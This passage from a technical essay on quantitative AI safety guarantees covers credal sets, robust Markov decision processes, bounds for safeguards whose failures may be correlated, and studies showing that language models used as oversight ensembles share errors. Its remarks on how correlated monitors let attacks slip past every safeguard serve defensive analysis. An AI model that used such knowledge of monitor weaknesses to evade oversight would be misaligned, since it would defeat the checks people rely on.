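The monitor's credal set isn't rectangular. Combining the amber risk from "all harm occurs under amber" with the blue risk from "all harm occurs under blue" gives a plant with a 2% risk under both lights, which no member of the set allows. Epstein and Schneider show that every credal set has a smallest rectangular set containing it. For the monitor, that larger set allows any risk from 0% to 2% under each light, whatever the risk under the other. It therefore includes a plant that never causes harm and a plant twice as dangerous as the real one, and so loses the only precise fact known, that the overall risk is 1%.

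Epstein and Schneider also describe a case in which the enlargement reverses a sensible choice. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red, between 15 and 45 are blue, and the rest are green. Someone draws a ball and announces only whether it is green. A cautious bettor compares a ticket that pays if the ball is red or green with one that pays if it is blue or green.

| Lowest probability of winning | "Red or green" | "Blue or green" |
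|---|---|---|
| Original set, before the announcement | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Original set, after "not green" | 2/5 | 1/3 |
| Rectangular set, before the announcement | 1/2 | 4/9 |

The bettor initially prefers the "blue or green" ticket, which wins with a probability of exactly 2/3. After learning that the ball is not green, the bettor prefers the "red or green" ticket, and after learning that it is green, the bettor knows both tickets win. With the rectangular set, the bettor prefers "red or green" from the start, which removes the conflict. However, that set allows the probability of red to range from 1/5 to 5/9, even though the bettor knows that a third of the balls are red.

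Economists call such conflicts dynamic inconsistency. People are dynamically consistent if they already rank one plan at least as high as another whenever they would do so no matter what they learned next. Epstein and Schneider (2003) proved that people who judge plans by their worst case are dynamically consistent if and only if their credal set is rectangular and they update it by the generalized Bayes rule. The operator who paid to keep the light covered had a credal set that wasn't rectangular.

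Epstein and Schneider defend the enlargement by distinguishing the models a person thinks possible from the set that represents the person's choices, which can be larger because it also reflects backward reasoning. That is fair for a theory of choice, but a risk bound is a claim about a plant, and a regulator who receives the 2% figure should know that it comes from a model nobody believes.

Rectangularity also depends on the order in which information arrives. Suppose harm has probability 1% and nobody knows anything about the light, including how often it is amber. If the operators learn first whether harm occurred and then which light came on, the set is rectangular and the stage-by-stage bound is 1%. With the same credal set, if they see the light first, the bound after either colour is 100%, because that colour might appear only when harm is coming. The stage-by-stage bound is the average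 of these, so it is also 100%.

### Robust Markov decision processes

Most work on long sequences of decisions uses Markov decision processes. At each step of such a process, a controller sees the current state and picks an action, and a table gives the probability of each possible next state. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Each move can also carry a reward or a penalty.

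To calculate risk for a fixed policy, let r(s, t) be the probability of reaching a harmful state within t more steps from state s. It is 1 if s is itself harmful. For any other state, r(s, 0) is 0, and

r(s, t + 1) = Σ P(s → s′) × r(s′, t),

where the sum runs over the next states s′. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single table with a set of tables, called an uncertainty set, and judges a policy by its worst result over the set. The natural way to adapt the formula is to maximise at every state:

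r(s, t + 1) = max over P of Σ P(s → s′) × r(s′, t).

Computing the bound stage by stage has the same weakness as averaging the monitor's bounds: the maxima at different states may come from different tables. The result is always sound, but it can be loose if the set doesn't allow tables to be mixed this way.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes two conditions that allow bounds to be computed stage by stage. An uncertainty set is s-rectangular if the transition probabilities out of each state can vary independently of those out of other states. It is (s,a)-rectangular if they can also vary independently for each action. If one unknown number, such as the friction of a floor, affects the transitions out of two different states, the set usually satisfies neither condition.

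Grand-Clément explains why these conditions make planning tractable by imagining an adversary who picks the worst table. In an s-rectangular set, the adversary makes a separate choice for each state, just as a controller does when choosing a policy. Finding the worst table is therefore an ordinary planning problem that the usual algorithms can solve. One of them repeats the maximisation until the values converge. If future rewards lose 10% of their weight at each step, each round reduces the remaining error by at least 10%, so 44 rounds reduce it at least a hundredfold.

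Suilen and Pérez (2026) show in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* that when linear constraints define an (s,a)-rectangular set, a computer can find the worst case of a given memoryless policy in polynomial time. This means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They also show that deciding whether any policy meets a given threshold is at least as hard as solving parity games, a class of two-player games with no known polynomial-time algorithm. A verifier mostly has the easier task of checking a policy that someone else has supplied.

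These results concern discounted totals, which aren't probabilities of harm. With a discount of 1% per step, harm a hundred steps away counts for 37% of its full weight. A safety specification would normally need a fixed horizon without discounting. Grand-Clément's results also hold in that case if each state has a separate copy for every time step.

### Planning without rectangularity

Uncertainty sets built from data are often not rectangular. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) use the observed history of a system to construct a region that contains the true table with confidence at least 1 − β. They choose the policy with the best worst case over this region, and its real performance is at least as good as that worst case with the same confidence. Such a region typically limits the total misfit with the data across all states, so if the estimate for one state is far off, the others must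 be close.

A rectangular set has to allow all the estimates to be far off at once. Suppose the region is a sphere in 25 unknowns, each belonging to a different state and having equal weight in the total risk. The smallest rectangular set containing the sphere is a cube, and the largest total error in the cube is five times the largest in the sphere. With d unknowns, the ratio is the square root of d.

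Keeping the original region makes computation harder. Wiesemann and colleagues proved that finding the best robust policy for a general uncertainty set is NP-hard, so an efficient method for it would also solve many famous problems that have no known efficient solution. Even evaluating a fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément proves this by adapting an argument from Joel Goh and coauthors, which uses the problem of deciding whether a traveller can visit every town on a map of one-way roads exactly once and return to the start.

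In the proof, the states are towns and the system can move only along roads. For each town, the probabilities of moving there from all the towns must sum to 1. This links the transitions out of different towns, so the set isn't rectangular. It also means that the average number of steps between visits to the starting town can't exceed the number of towns. The system earns a reward at each visit to the start, and later rewards count for less. The total reward is lowest if every return takes exactly as many steps as there are towns, which is possible only if some tour visits every town once before returning to the start. Calculating the worst case would therefore show whether such a tour exists.

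Li (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that finding the best policy can be NP-hard even when the set contains only two possible tables, if the policy can't randomise and depends only on the time and the current state. If it can randomise, a search that makes small improvements may get stuck at a policy that isn't the best. But checking a given policy against both tables takes only two ordinary calculations, so verification remains easy in this case even though designing the policy can be hard.

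Restricting how the unknowns are linked may also help. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies sets with a single limit on the total deviation from a best guess, whereas an earlier hardness proof uses many constraints at once. A single limit can make a risk bound much lower. For example, if a run has ten stages, each with a best-guess risk of 0.1%, and the errors in these guesses total at most 0.5 percentage points, the risk for the whole run is at most about 1.5%. A stage-by-stage calculation gives about 5.8% because it allows the full 0.5 points at every stage.

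In general, a better recursion can't recover that difference, so a designer who wants the 1.5% has to analyse the run as a whole. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that s-rectangular and (s,a)-rectangular sets are the only general types for which a stage-by-stage method works. Particular sets outside these types can also be compatible with it, but they don't lead to a genuinely different assessment of a policy.

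### Unknowns fixed once or redrawn at each step

The looseness of a rectangular bound is an error only if the worst case can't change from step to step. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a delivery drone. A dented blade makes the drone drift with a probability that is unknown but constant throughout the flight. Wind also makes it drift, but with a probability that changes along the way. Some cases fall in between, such as a city that tries several positions for its drone detectors and then fixes them permanently.

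An example adapted from Grand-Clément shows how much this can matter. A valve feeds one of two tanks, and each switch wears it slightly. In one model the valve always goes to tank 0 at the next step, and in the other it always goes to tank 1. The valve starts at tank 0 and runs for ten steps.

| What is unknown | Largest expected number of switches |
|---|---|
| Which of the two models is right | 1 |
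| A fixed probability of going to tank 0 at each step | About 5 |
| Which model applies, chosen afresh at each step | 10 |

If one model is right throughout, the valve switches at most once. If the valve goes to tank 0 with a fixed probability λ at each step, it switches with probability 2λ(1 − λ) at each step after the first, which is at most one half. If the models can alternate, the valve switches at every step.

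The first two rows differ because mixing whole models isn't the same as mixing their transition probabilities. Earlier sections left out mixtures because the extreme points gave the bounds. That shortcut works for mixtures of whole models but fails for the second row, where the worst case is at λ ≈ 0.47 and neither extreme comes close to it.

A rectangular set gives the same answer as the third row, because it contains a table that sends the valve from tank 0 to tank 1 and from tank 1 to tank 0. Grand-Clément proves that, for any policy that depends only on the current state, letting an adversary redraw the unknown after seeing each state has the same worst case as fixing one table from the smallest s-rectangular set. Enlarging the set therefore means assuming that the unknown can change.

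That assumption also removes the benefit of learning. Suppose one of two buttons is safe and the other causes a failure. If the safe button never changes, a controller can press one at random, observe the result, and press the safe one from then on. Its expected number of failures is one half, however many times it has to press. If the safe button can change before every press, the controller can guarantee no better than an average of half a failure per press, or five in ten presses. A bound that allows redrawing therefore greatly overstates the risk of a system that learns the fixed features of its surroundings.

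Bovy and colleagues cite a 2005 proof by Garud Iyengar that the two assumptions lead to the same result for (s,a)-rectangular sets with discounted rewards, provided the controller can see the full state. The best controller then needs no memory, so an adversary gains nothing by choosing differently when the same state and action recur.

Bovy and colleagues show that this can fail when the controller sees only part of the state. In their example, the set is (s,a)-rectangular, and the best guaranteed reward is 66⅔ if the unknown is fixed but 65½ if it can change. The controller relies on memory here, and an adversary can exploit this by making later choices depend on earlier observations. The difference is much larger in another of their examples, where the best guaranteed reward is 150 if the adversary must choose before the controller acts and 30 if the adversary can respond to the action.

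A monitored plant is only partly observed, because its lights don't show whether harm is coming. Its safety claim should therefore specify which unknowns can change and what those changes can depend on, even if the uncertainty set is rectangular.

### A chance of model error at every step

As described in the first section, Dalrymple and colleagues allow for model error with a guarantee of (1 − ε)^n over n steps, if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step. Whether this guarantee is correct depends on what "per step" means.

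Suppose ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right at all the earlier ones. The chance of an error-free run is the product

P(right at step 1) × P(right at step 2 | right at step 1) × …,

with n factors, each at least 1 − ε. The formula therefore holds, and the errors need not be independent. The limit applies separately after each error-free history, so multiplying the stages loses nothing.

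Now suppose ε limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, averaged over what might have happened before. For example, a model might fail at exactly one of 100 steps, each equally likely. The chance of an error at any step is 1%, but an error-free run is impossible. If the first step goes well, the chance of an error at the second is 1 in 99, then 1 in 98 at the third, and so on up to certainty at the last. In general, the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the chances at each step, so the chance of an error-free run over n steps is at least 1 − nε, or zero if that is negative. The example meets this bound exactly, so no better general guarantee is possible.

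The table gives both guarantees for ε = 0.01.

| Steps | ε holds given the earlier steps | ε holds only for each step alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 90% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 50% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 0% |

The 37% in the first section, for 10,000 steps with ε at one in ten thousand, would also fall to zero.

A log showing that a model was wrong in 1% of its steps supports only the weaker reading, because the error rate doesn't determine how the errors are grouped. In 100 runs of 100 steps each, the errors could all fall in one run, leaving 99% of runs free of errors, or fall once in every run, leaving none. The stronger reading requires evidence that the error rate stays below ε after every kind of history the deployed system might produce. This is hard to show, since Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect powerful AI to create situations without precedent.

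For a strong guarantee, though, the two readings require almost the same accuracy. To be 99% sure of an error-free run of 100 steps, a designer needs ε to be at most 0.01005% on the stronger reading and 0.01% on the weaker one. The designer can therefore use 1 − nε with almost no extra accuracy and without showing how errors at different steps are related.

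## Combining modules whose dependence is unknown

A designer may have a risk bound for each module of a system but know nothing about how the modules' failures are related. The separate bounds still imply a sound bound for the whole system. How much looser this bound is than the one for independent failures depends on whether the system fails only when all of its modules fail or when any one of them does.

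### Redundant modules and modules in series

Let A and B be the events that two safeguards fail, with P(A) ≤ a and P(B) ≤ b. Whenever both fail, A occurs and so does B, so

P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b).

No smaller bound is sound, because the more reliable safeguard might fail only when the other does. For the chance that at least one fails,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) ≤ a + b,

with a cap of 1. This bound is tight too, because the safeguards might never fail together. With more modules, the bound for "all fail" is the smallest of the separate bounds, and the bound for "any fails" is their sum. Mathematicians call these the Fréchet bounds, after Maurice Fréchet.

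| System | Bound if failures are independent | Bound if dependence is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Two redundant safeguards, each failing with probability at most 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| 100 modules in series, each failing with probability at most 0.00001 | 0.0009995 | 0.001 |

The redundant system fails only if both safeguards fail, and not knowing their dependence raises its risk bound a thousandfold. The series system fails if any module fails, and not knowing the dependence raises its bound by about 0.05%.

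A third redundant safeguard would lower the independent bound to one in a billion but leave the Fréchet bound at 0.001. For modules in series, the Fréchet bound is at most about 1.58 times the independent bound. If the modules' bounds add up to s, independent failures at those rates give a system risk of at least 1 − e^(−s), while the Fréchet bound is the smaller of s and 1. The ratio between these two values is greatest when s is 1.

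Many systems mix the two arrangements. Suppose a process has 100 stages with two safeguards each, every safeguard fails with probability at most 0.001, and the process fails if both safeguards at any one stage fail. With no knowledge of dependence, the bound is 100 × 0.001, or 10%. If the designer can show that the two safeguards at each stage are independent of each other, the bound falls to 0.01%, even if nothing is known about how the stages are related. If the designer can show only that the stages are independent of one another, the bound falls to about 9.5%. Studying the dependence between safeguards that back each other up is therefore worthwhile.

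Majority voting can make a system more likely to fail than a single module. Suppose three modules vote, each fails with probability p, and the system fails when at least two of them do. The average number of module failures is 3p, and each system failure involves at least two, so the system fails with probability at most 3p/2. It reaches this bound if each pair fails together with probability p/2 and all three never fail together. For p = 0.001, the bound is 0.0015, compared with 0.001 for a single module and about 0.000003 for three independent modules.

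Dalrymple and colleagues give a product rule for redundant components that assumes the components are independent. They suggest applying it to a vehicle that detects objects with lidar, cameras and radar, and to an ensemble of different models used to detect malicious inputs. Independence is more plausible for the vehicle's sensors, which work on different physical principles, than for models trained on much the same text.

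### What independence means for a credal set

The obvious way to extend independence to a credal set is to require it under every distribution in the set. This requirement, called strict independence, places the whole set on the surface of independence and conflicts with convexity.

Cozman, in *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence*, illustrates the conflict with an example from Richard Jeffrey. Two events are independent under each of two distributions. Both events have probability 1/3 under one distribution and 2/3 under the other, so they occur together with probability 1/9 or 4/9. In an equal mixture of the two distributions, each event has probability 1/2, and the probability of both is

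½ × 1/9 + ½ × 4/9 = 5/18,

whereas independence requires ½ × ½, or 1/4. Under the mixture, seeing one event is evidence for the distribution that makes both events likely.

The same arithmetic applies to programs that face inputs of varying difficulty. Suppose two programs each fail on 1% of the hardest tenth of inputs, independently within that tenth, and never fail on the rest. Each fails on 0.1% of all inputs, so the product rule gives a joint failure rate of one input in a million. The actual rate is 0.1 × 0.01², or one in 100,000.

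Theorists have proposed several weaker notions, some of which survive mixing.

| Notion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Strict independence | A and B are independent under every distribution in the set |
| Strong independence | A and B are independent under every extreme point of the set |
| Epistemic irrelevance of B to A | Learning whether B occurred leaves the bounds for A unchanged |
| Epistemic independence | B is epistemically irrelevant to A, and A to B |

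Strong independence suits a group of experts who agree that two modules are unrelated but disagree about their failure rates. As before, the mixtures don't change the bounds. In Jeffrey's example, the highest probability of a joint failure is still 4/9, the product of the two upper probabilities. Mixing is a problem when an engineer knows only an average rate, as with the hard and easy inputs.

Even under strong independence, one safeguard's failure can be informative about another's. Cozman cites an example by de Campos and Moral that amounts to a credal set with two extreme points, one where both safeguards always work and one where both always fail. The safeguards are trivially independent under each extreme point, yet if one fails even once, we can infer that the other will fail too.

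For two redundant safeguards, the product rule needs only a weak condition, because

P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A | B).

If the bound a still holds for A after B has failed, the joint bound is a × b. Epistemic irrelevance of B to A is therefore enough, but this irrelevance holds in one direction only, which can matter when new data arrive. Suppose both bounds are 0.001, and tests then show that A fails with probability at most 0.0001 overall. The joint bound stays at 0.000001 unless the tests included enough cases in which B had failed, because A may fail ten times as often in those cases.

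A designer can also lose independence by storing only a credal set's lower and upper probabilities. Chrisman (2013), in *Independence with Lower and Upper Probabilities*, considers two independent coins, each of which lands heads with a probability between 1/4 and 3/4. Even if the lower and upper probability of every set of outcomes is stored, some distributions in which the coins are dependent also fit those bounds. When all the distributions that fit are conditioned on the first toss, the interval for heads on the second widens to between 1/8 and 7/8, whichever way the first coin lands. This is improper dilation in Pedersen and Wheeler's sense, because the coins are independent.

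### Computing a joint bound with a credal network

The designer of a system with many modules needs a way to state which modules affect which others. *30 Years of Credal Networks* (Mauá and Cozman, 2021) explains the usual method using a 1951 American intelligence report on whether the Soviet Union would invade Yugoslavia. The report called an attack "a serious possibility", but when its writers were asked for a number, they could agree only on a probability between 20% and 80%.

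A credal network represents such a problem as a diagram. An arrow runs from each variable to those it directly influences, and the arrows never form a cycle. For example, an arrow runs from the decision to invade to the attack. The variables with arrows into a given variable are its parents. Each variable has a local credal set for every combination of its parents' values. If every local set contains one distribution, the credal network is an ordinary Bayesian network.

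Under strong independence, the designer picks one extreme point q from each local set and multiplies them:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = q(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × q(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

The joint credal set contains every product of one distribution from each module's credal set, along with all mixtures of these products. The risk bound is the highest probability of harm under any product. Any distribution for one module can be combined with any distribution for another, which rules out joint sets like the one where either both safeguards always work or both always fail.

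Mauá, de Campos and colleagues (2013), in *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks*, work through a network of three variables. In effect, two switches are each off with a probability between 0.4 and 0.5, and a third variable records whether they match. The extreme points give:

| First switch off | Second switch off | Probability of a match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 |
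| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |

The probability of a match is therefore between 0.50 and 0.52. If the designer assumes only that each switch is epistemically irrelevant to the other, the lower bound falls to 5/11, or about 0.45. Cozman lists the distribution that gives this bound, in which both switches are off with probability 2/11 and each of the other three outcomes has probability 3/11. Each switch is then off with probability 0.4 if the other is off and 0.5 if the other is on, so the switches are dependent even though both probabilities are within the permitted range. Another distribution on Cozman's list raises the upper bound to 5/9, or about 0.56. Epistemic irrelevance is thus enough to bound the chance that two safeguards both fail, but strong independence gives tighter bounds for a system that compares two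 modules' outputs.

Listing the products soon becomes impractical. Twenty local sets with two extreme points each give about a million products, and a hundred give about 10³⁰. Better algorithms exist for some networks, but Mauá, de Campos and colleagues show that the general problem is hard.

| Shape of the network | Strong independence | Epistemic irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Tree: each variable has at most one parent, and there are no loops | NP-hard | Polynomial time |
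| No loops, but some variables have several parents | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Loops, ignoring the direction of the arrows | NP^PP-hard | NP^PP-hard |

The last class, NP^PP, contains problems that combine a search through many candidates with a difficult probability calculation for each one. *On the Complexity of Propositional and Relational Credal Networks* (Cozman and Mauá) places inference in Bayesian networks in PP, so the search comes from the credal sets.

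There is an exception for modules that either fail or don't. *Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks Associated with Imprecise and Qualitative Probabilistic Assesments* (2012) explains that polynomial-time algorithms exist under strong independence if all variables have two values and the network has no loops. But safety systems often contain loops. For example, one power supply may feed two safeguards that protect the same plant. The paper shows that computing with such a network is about as hard as computing with a Bayesian network of the same shape, if the parts with loops have precise probabilities and connect to each other without forming more loops. A designer who can't measure every module precisely should therefore start with the ones in loops.

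Assuming epistemic irrelevance makes some other calculations feasible, but *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* (2017) warns that the resulting bounds may be too conservative for practical use.

### Whether separately written programs fail independently

Engineers have long hoped to make software reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority's output. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reported a large test of whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more.

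Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent.

Some pairs were far worse. One version from the University of Virginia failed 323 tests, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed all of those too. The Irvine version failed 936 tests in total, so independence predicts about 0.3 shared failures. The pair instead reached the Fréchet upper bound of 323. Another Virginia version, however, shared only 2 of its 53 failures with the least reliable Irvine version.

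Many of the shared faults were subtle. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper had claimed only that such systems may be less reliable than independence predicts, not that they are useless.

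Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the initial tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against about 115 expected under independence. The most common error was to compute the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the programming language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

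Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. However, one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and any two better programs can outvote it. Voting removed the unusual errors but almost none of the shared ones. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 68% never failed, and the rest failed about 416 times on average and never more than 419.

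In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models write programs for 224 problems of medium difficulty. About 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent, rising to 72% on edge cases such as maximum-size inputs. Voting among three programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.90, which was 43% of the gain that independence would have brought. When the same model wrote all three, the share was 27%. Varying the prompts barely helped, so a designer who wants diversity should vary the models.

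### Language models that make the same mistakes

The ensemble that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest would use models directly as safeguards, so it matters whether models err on the same inputs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a measure called error consistency. Let c be the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and let c₀ be the share expected if they were independent. The measure is

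(c − c₀) / (1 − c₀).

If two models are each right on 90% of questions, then c₀ is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. If they are in fact both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, the measure is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refine the measure to account for the models' confidence and to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They applied it to 130 models, comparing models of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that more accurate models overlapped more in their mistakes. Better safeguards may therefore be less independent, which would offset part of the gain from their lower failure rates.

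*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 349 models on one set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% if wrong answers were chosen at random. Among 71 models on another set of 14,042 questions, it was 60%, compared with 33% at random. These figures matter for a system that raises an alarm when two models' answers differ, because a shared wrong answer triggers no alarm. They don't show how often both models are wrong, so they can't replace the product rule.

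More recent models can agree even more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. All fifteen were wrong on 1.6% of questions, compared with a Fréchet upper bound of 9.5%, the best model's error rate. If their errors were independent, all fifteen would be wrong on less than 0.001% of questions, even with each of the other fourteen models wrong half the time.

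*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since all good forecasters err in the same direction when something unlikely happens. Individual people also tend to be noisier, which lowers the correlation between their errors even if they share the same misconceptions. The gap therefore probably overstates how much more the models have in common.

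### What a limit on shared failures buys

A designer who can't show independence may still be able to limit how often two safeguards fail together. In a simple common-cause model, a share β of each safeguard's failures comes from a cause that disables both, such as a power cut, and the other failures are independent. If each safeguard fails with probability p, then approximately

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

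For p = 0.001, this gives:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Probability that both fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.000001 |
| 1% | 0.000011 |
| 10% | 0.000101 |
| 100% | 0.001 |

A common-cause share of 10% gives a bound about ten times lower than the Fréchet bound, but a hundred times higher than the independent one. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the common cause. Adding a third safeguard that the same cause also disables lowers the risk only from 0.000101 to 0.000100, whereas halving the common-cause share nearly halves it. The designer would do better to give the existing safeguards separate power supplies than to add a third.

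In a series system, common causes reduce the risk. If 10% of each module's failures in the 100-module system come from a cause that disables all 100 at once, the failures overlap more, and the chance that at least one module fails drops from 0.0009995 to about 0.0009.

The designer can get a similar bound for redundant safeguards without assuming that their failures are independent. If B fails in at most 10% of the cases in which A fails, for whatever reason, then both fail with probability at most 0.1 × 0.001, or 0.0001. This claim needs much less evidence than independence. Under the first section's 5% cut-off for failure-free test runs, 29 recorded failures of A are enough if B worked in all of them. To support the product rule in the same way, the designer would have to show that B fails in at most 0.1% of those cases, which takes about 3,000 recorded failures of A. If A fails once in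 a thousand runs, the designer would need about 3 million runs instead of 29,000.

Such testing becomes infeasible for still more reliable systems. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify the independence assumption at the reliability life-critical software needs, and that subjective arguments for it are too weak to justify treating it as an axiom.

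The records must also match the conditions of use. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, one program shared about 4% of the other's failures in one of the pairs above and 100% in the other pair, so a figure for one pair of safeguards can't be assumed to hold for another. Attackers look for inputs that defeat every safeguard at once, so a 10% share measured on ordinary inputs doesn't limit the risk for an ensemble meant to catch malicious ones. The ensemble's designer could instead collect 29 attacks that got past one model and check that the other caught them all, but this would be relevant evidence only if the attackers had been trying to defeat both.

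## Modules that share an unknown quantity

Two modules can depend on the same unknown quantity, such as the friction of a floor or the wiring of a sensor. A bound for the whole system should use the same value of that quantity in both modules. The standard mathematics for chaining credal sets doesn't keep track of which quantities are shared, so the risk bound for the same two modules can depend on the order in which a designer writes them down.

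### The same draws in two orders

Suppose a controller tosses a fair coin to decide which of two pumps gets the coolant. One pump is faulty, but nobody knows which, and harm occurs if the coolant goes to it. A program can model the route as a fair draw and the faulty pump as a Knightian draw, which has no known odds. Harm occurs if the two draws match.

The probability of harm depends on the order of the draws, as it did with the coin toss and the unconstrained choice in the first section. If the Knightian draw comes first, the probability is exactly ½. If the program makes the fair draw first and then a Knightian draw in each of the two branches, the probability can be anything from 0 to 1.

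This is the two-coin case of dilation, except that the unknown is chosen after the signal. The interval for the whole program is therefore 0 to 1 even before anyone sees how the fair coin lands.

Either order can be the right model. Making the Knightian choice before the random one suits a manufacturing defect, and making it afterward suits a saboteur who damages a pump after seeing the route. *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* (2024) treats Knightian choices as an adversary's moves, so it matters whether the adversary moves before or after a coin flip. But a designer worried about a defect shouldn't get the bound for a saboteur just because two lines of the program are in the wrong order.

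### Why the usual construction depends on order

In his first programme thesis, Dalrymple asked for a framework that handles Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty "within one monad". A footnote gives three candidates, including the convex powerset of distributions. A monad is a standard way to chain the steps of a program when their results carry extra information, such as probabilities. It consists of a way to package a plain result and a rule for feeding a packaged result into the next step.

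For ordinary probability, the package is a distribution. The rule runs the second step on every possible result of the first and averages the resulting distributions, weighted by the first step's probabilities. In the convex powerset of distributions, the package is a credal set. The rule computes the same weighted average for every way of choosing one distribution from the first step's set and, for each result of that step, one distribution from the second step's set for that result. The new credal set contains all these averages and their mixtures.

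A monad is commutative if two steps can always change places when neither uses the other's result. Ordinary probability has this property, since it makes no difference whether a program rolls a die before or after tossing a coin. The convex powerset doesn't have it, as the pumps show:

Fair draw first: ½ × [0, 1] + ½ × [0, 1] = [0, 1]

Knightian draw first: ½ for either faulty pump, and so ½ for every mixture

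In the first line, the rule picks the worst value of the unknown separately after each result, just as it could in a rectangular set. This failure is easy to miss. According to *Compositional Imprecise Probability* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2025), it apparently contradicts a 2008 lemma by Bart Jacobs.

### Reasonable rules that conflict

Liell-Cock and Staton set two requirements for a programming language for credal sets. First, a designer must be able to swap two steps if neither uses the other's result, and to delete a step whose result nobody uses. The designer could then draw a model as boxes joined by wires, without saying which box runs first. Second, the usual rules for "if-then-else" must hold. In particular, if both branches begin with the same step, the designer can move that step in front of the branches, which programmers call hoisting.

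They test these requirements on two programs that return red, green or blue. The first makes one Knightian draw, x, and tosses a fair coin. On heads, it returns red if x is true and green otherwise. On tails, it returns red if x is true and blue otherwise. If x is true, the result is always red, and if x is false, it is green or blue with equal probability. The credal set consists of these two distributions and their mixtures.

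The second program makes two Knightian draws, x and y, and uses y instead of x on tails. Because x and y can differ, the credal set gains two extreme points, which are an even chance of red or green and an even chance of red or blue. The probability of red ranges from 0 to 1 in both programs, but only the first guarantees that green and blue are equally likely. If green scores 10, blue scores −10 and red scores 0, the average score is 0 in the first program and anywhere from −5 to 5 in the second.

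The two programs clearly differ, yet the requirements force them to be equal:

| Step | Program | Rule used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draw x, toss the coin, then use x in both branches | (first program) |
| 2 | Toss the coin, draw x, then use x in both branches | Steps can change places |
| 3 | Toss the coin, then draw x inside each branch | Hoisting, in reverse |
| 4 | The same, but call the draw y on tails | Variables can be renamed |
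| 5 | Draw both x and y inside each branch, and use only one | Unused steps make no difference |
| 6 | Toss the coin, draw x and y, then use x on heads and y on tails | Hoisting |
| 7 | Draw x and y, toss the coin, then use x on heads and y on tails | Steps can change places (second program) |

The problem starts at step 3, where the program no longer records whether the two branches use the same draw. For the pumps, the same seven steps would turn a probability of ½ into an interval from 0 to 1. The convex powerset avoids the contradiction because it does not allow the swap in step 2.

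Another plausible rule causes even more trouble. Nobody knows the odds of a Knightian draw, so it might seem harmless to let a designer swap its labels "true" and "false". Write t ⊕ u for a Knightian choice between t and u, and t + u for a fair toss between them. Liell-Cock and Staton give this argument, which goes back to the mathematicians Beno Eckmann and Peter Hilton:

t ⊕ u = (t ⊕ u) + (t ⊕ u), because a toss between identical options changes nothing

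= (t ⊕ u) + (u ⊕ t), by swapping the Knightian labels

= (t + u) ⊕ (u + t), because the toss and the choice can change places

= (t + u) ⊕ (t + u), by swapping the coin's labels

= t + u, because a choice between identical options changes nothing

A Knightian choice would then be the same as a fair coin toss, and a completely unknown risk would have a probability of exactly one half. White's principle of indifference gives this answer, which credal sets are meant to avoid.

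### Giving each unknown a name

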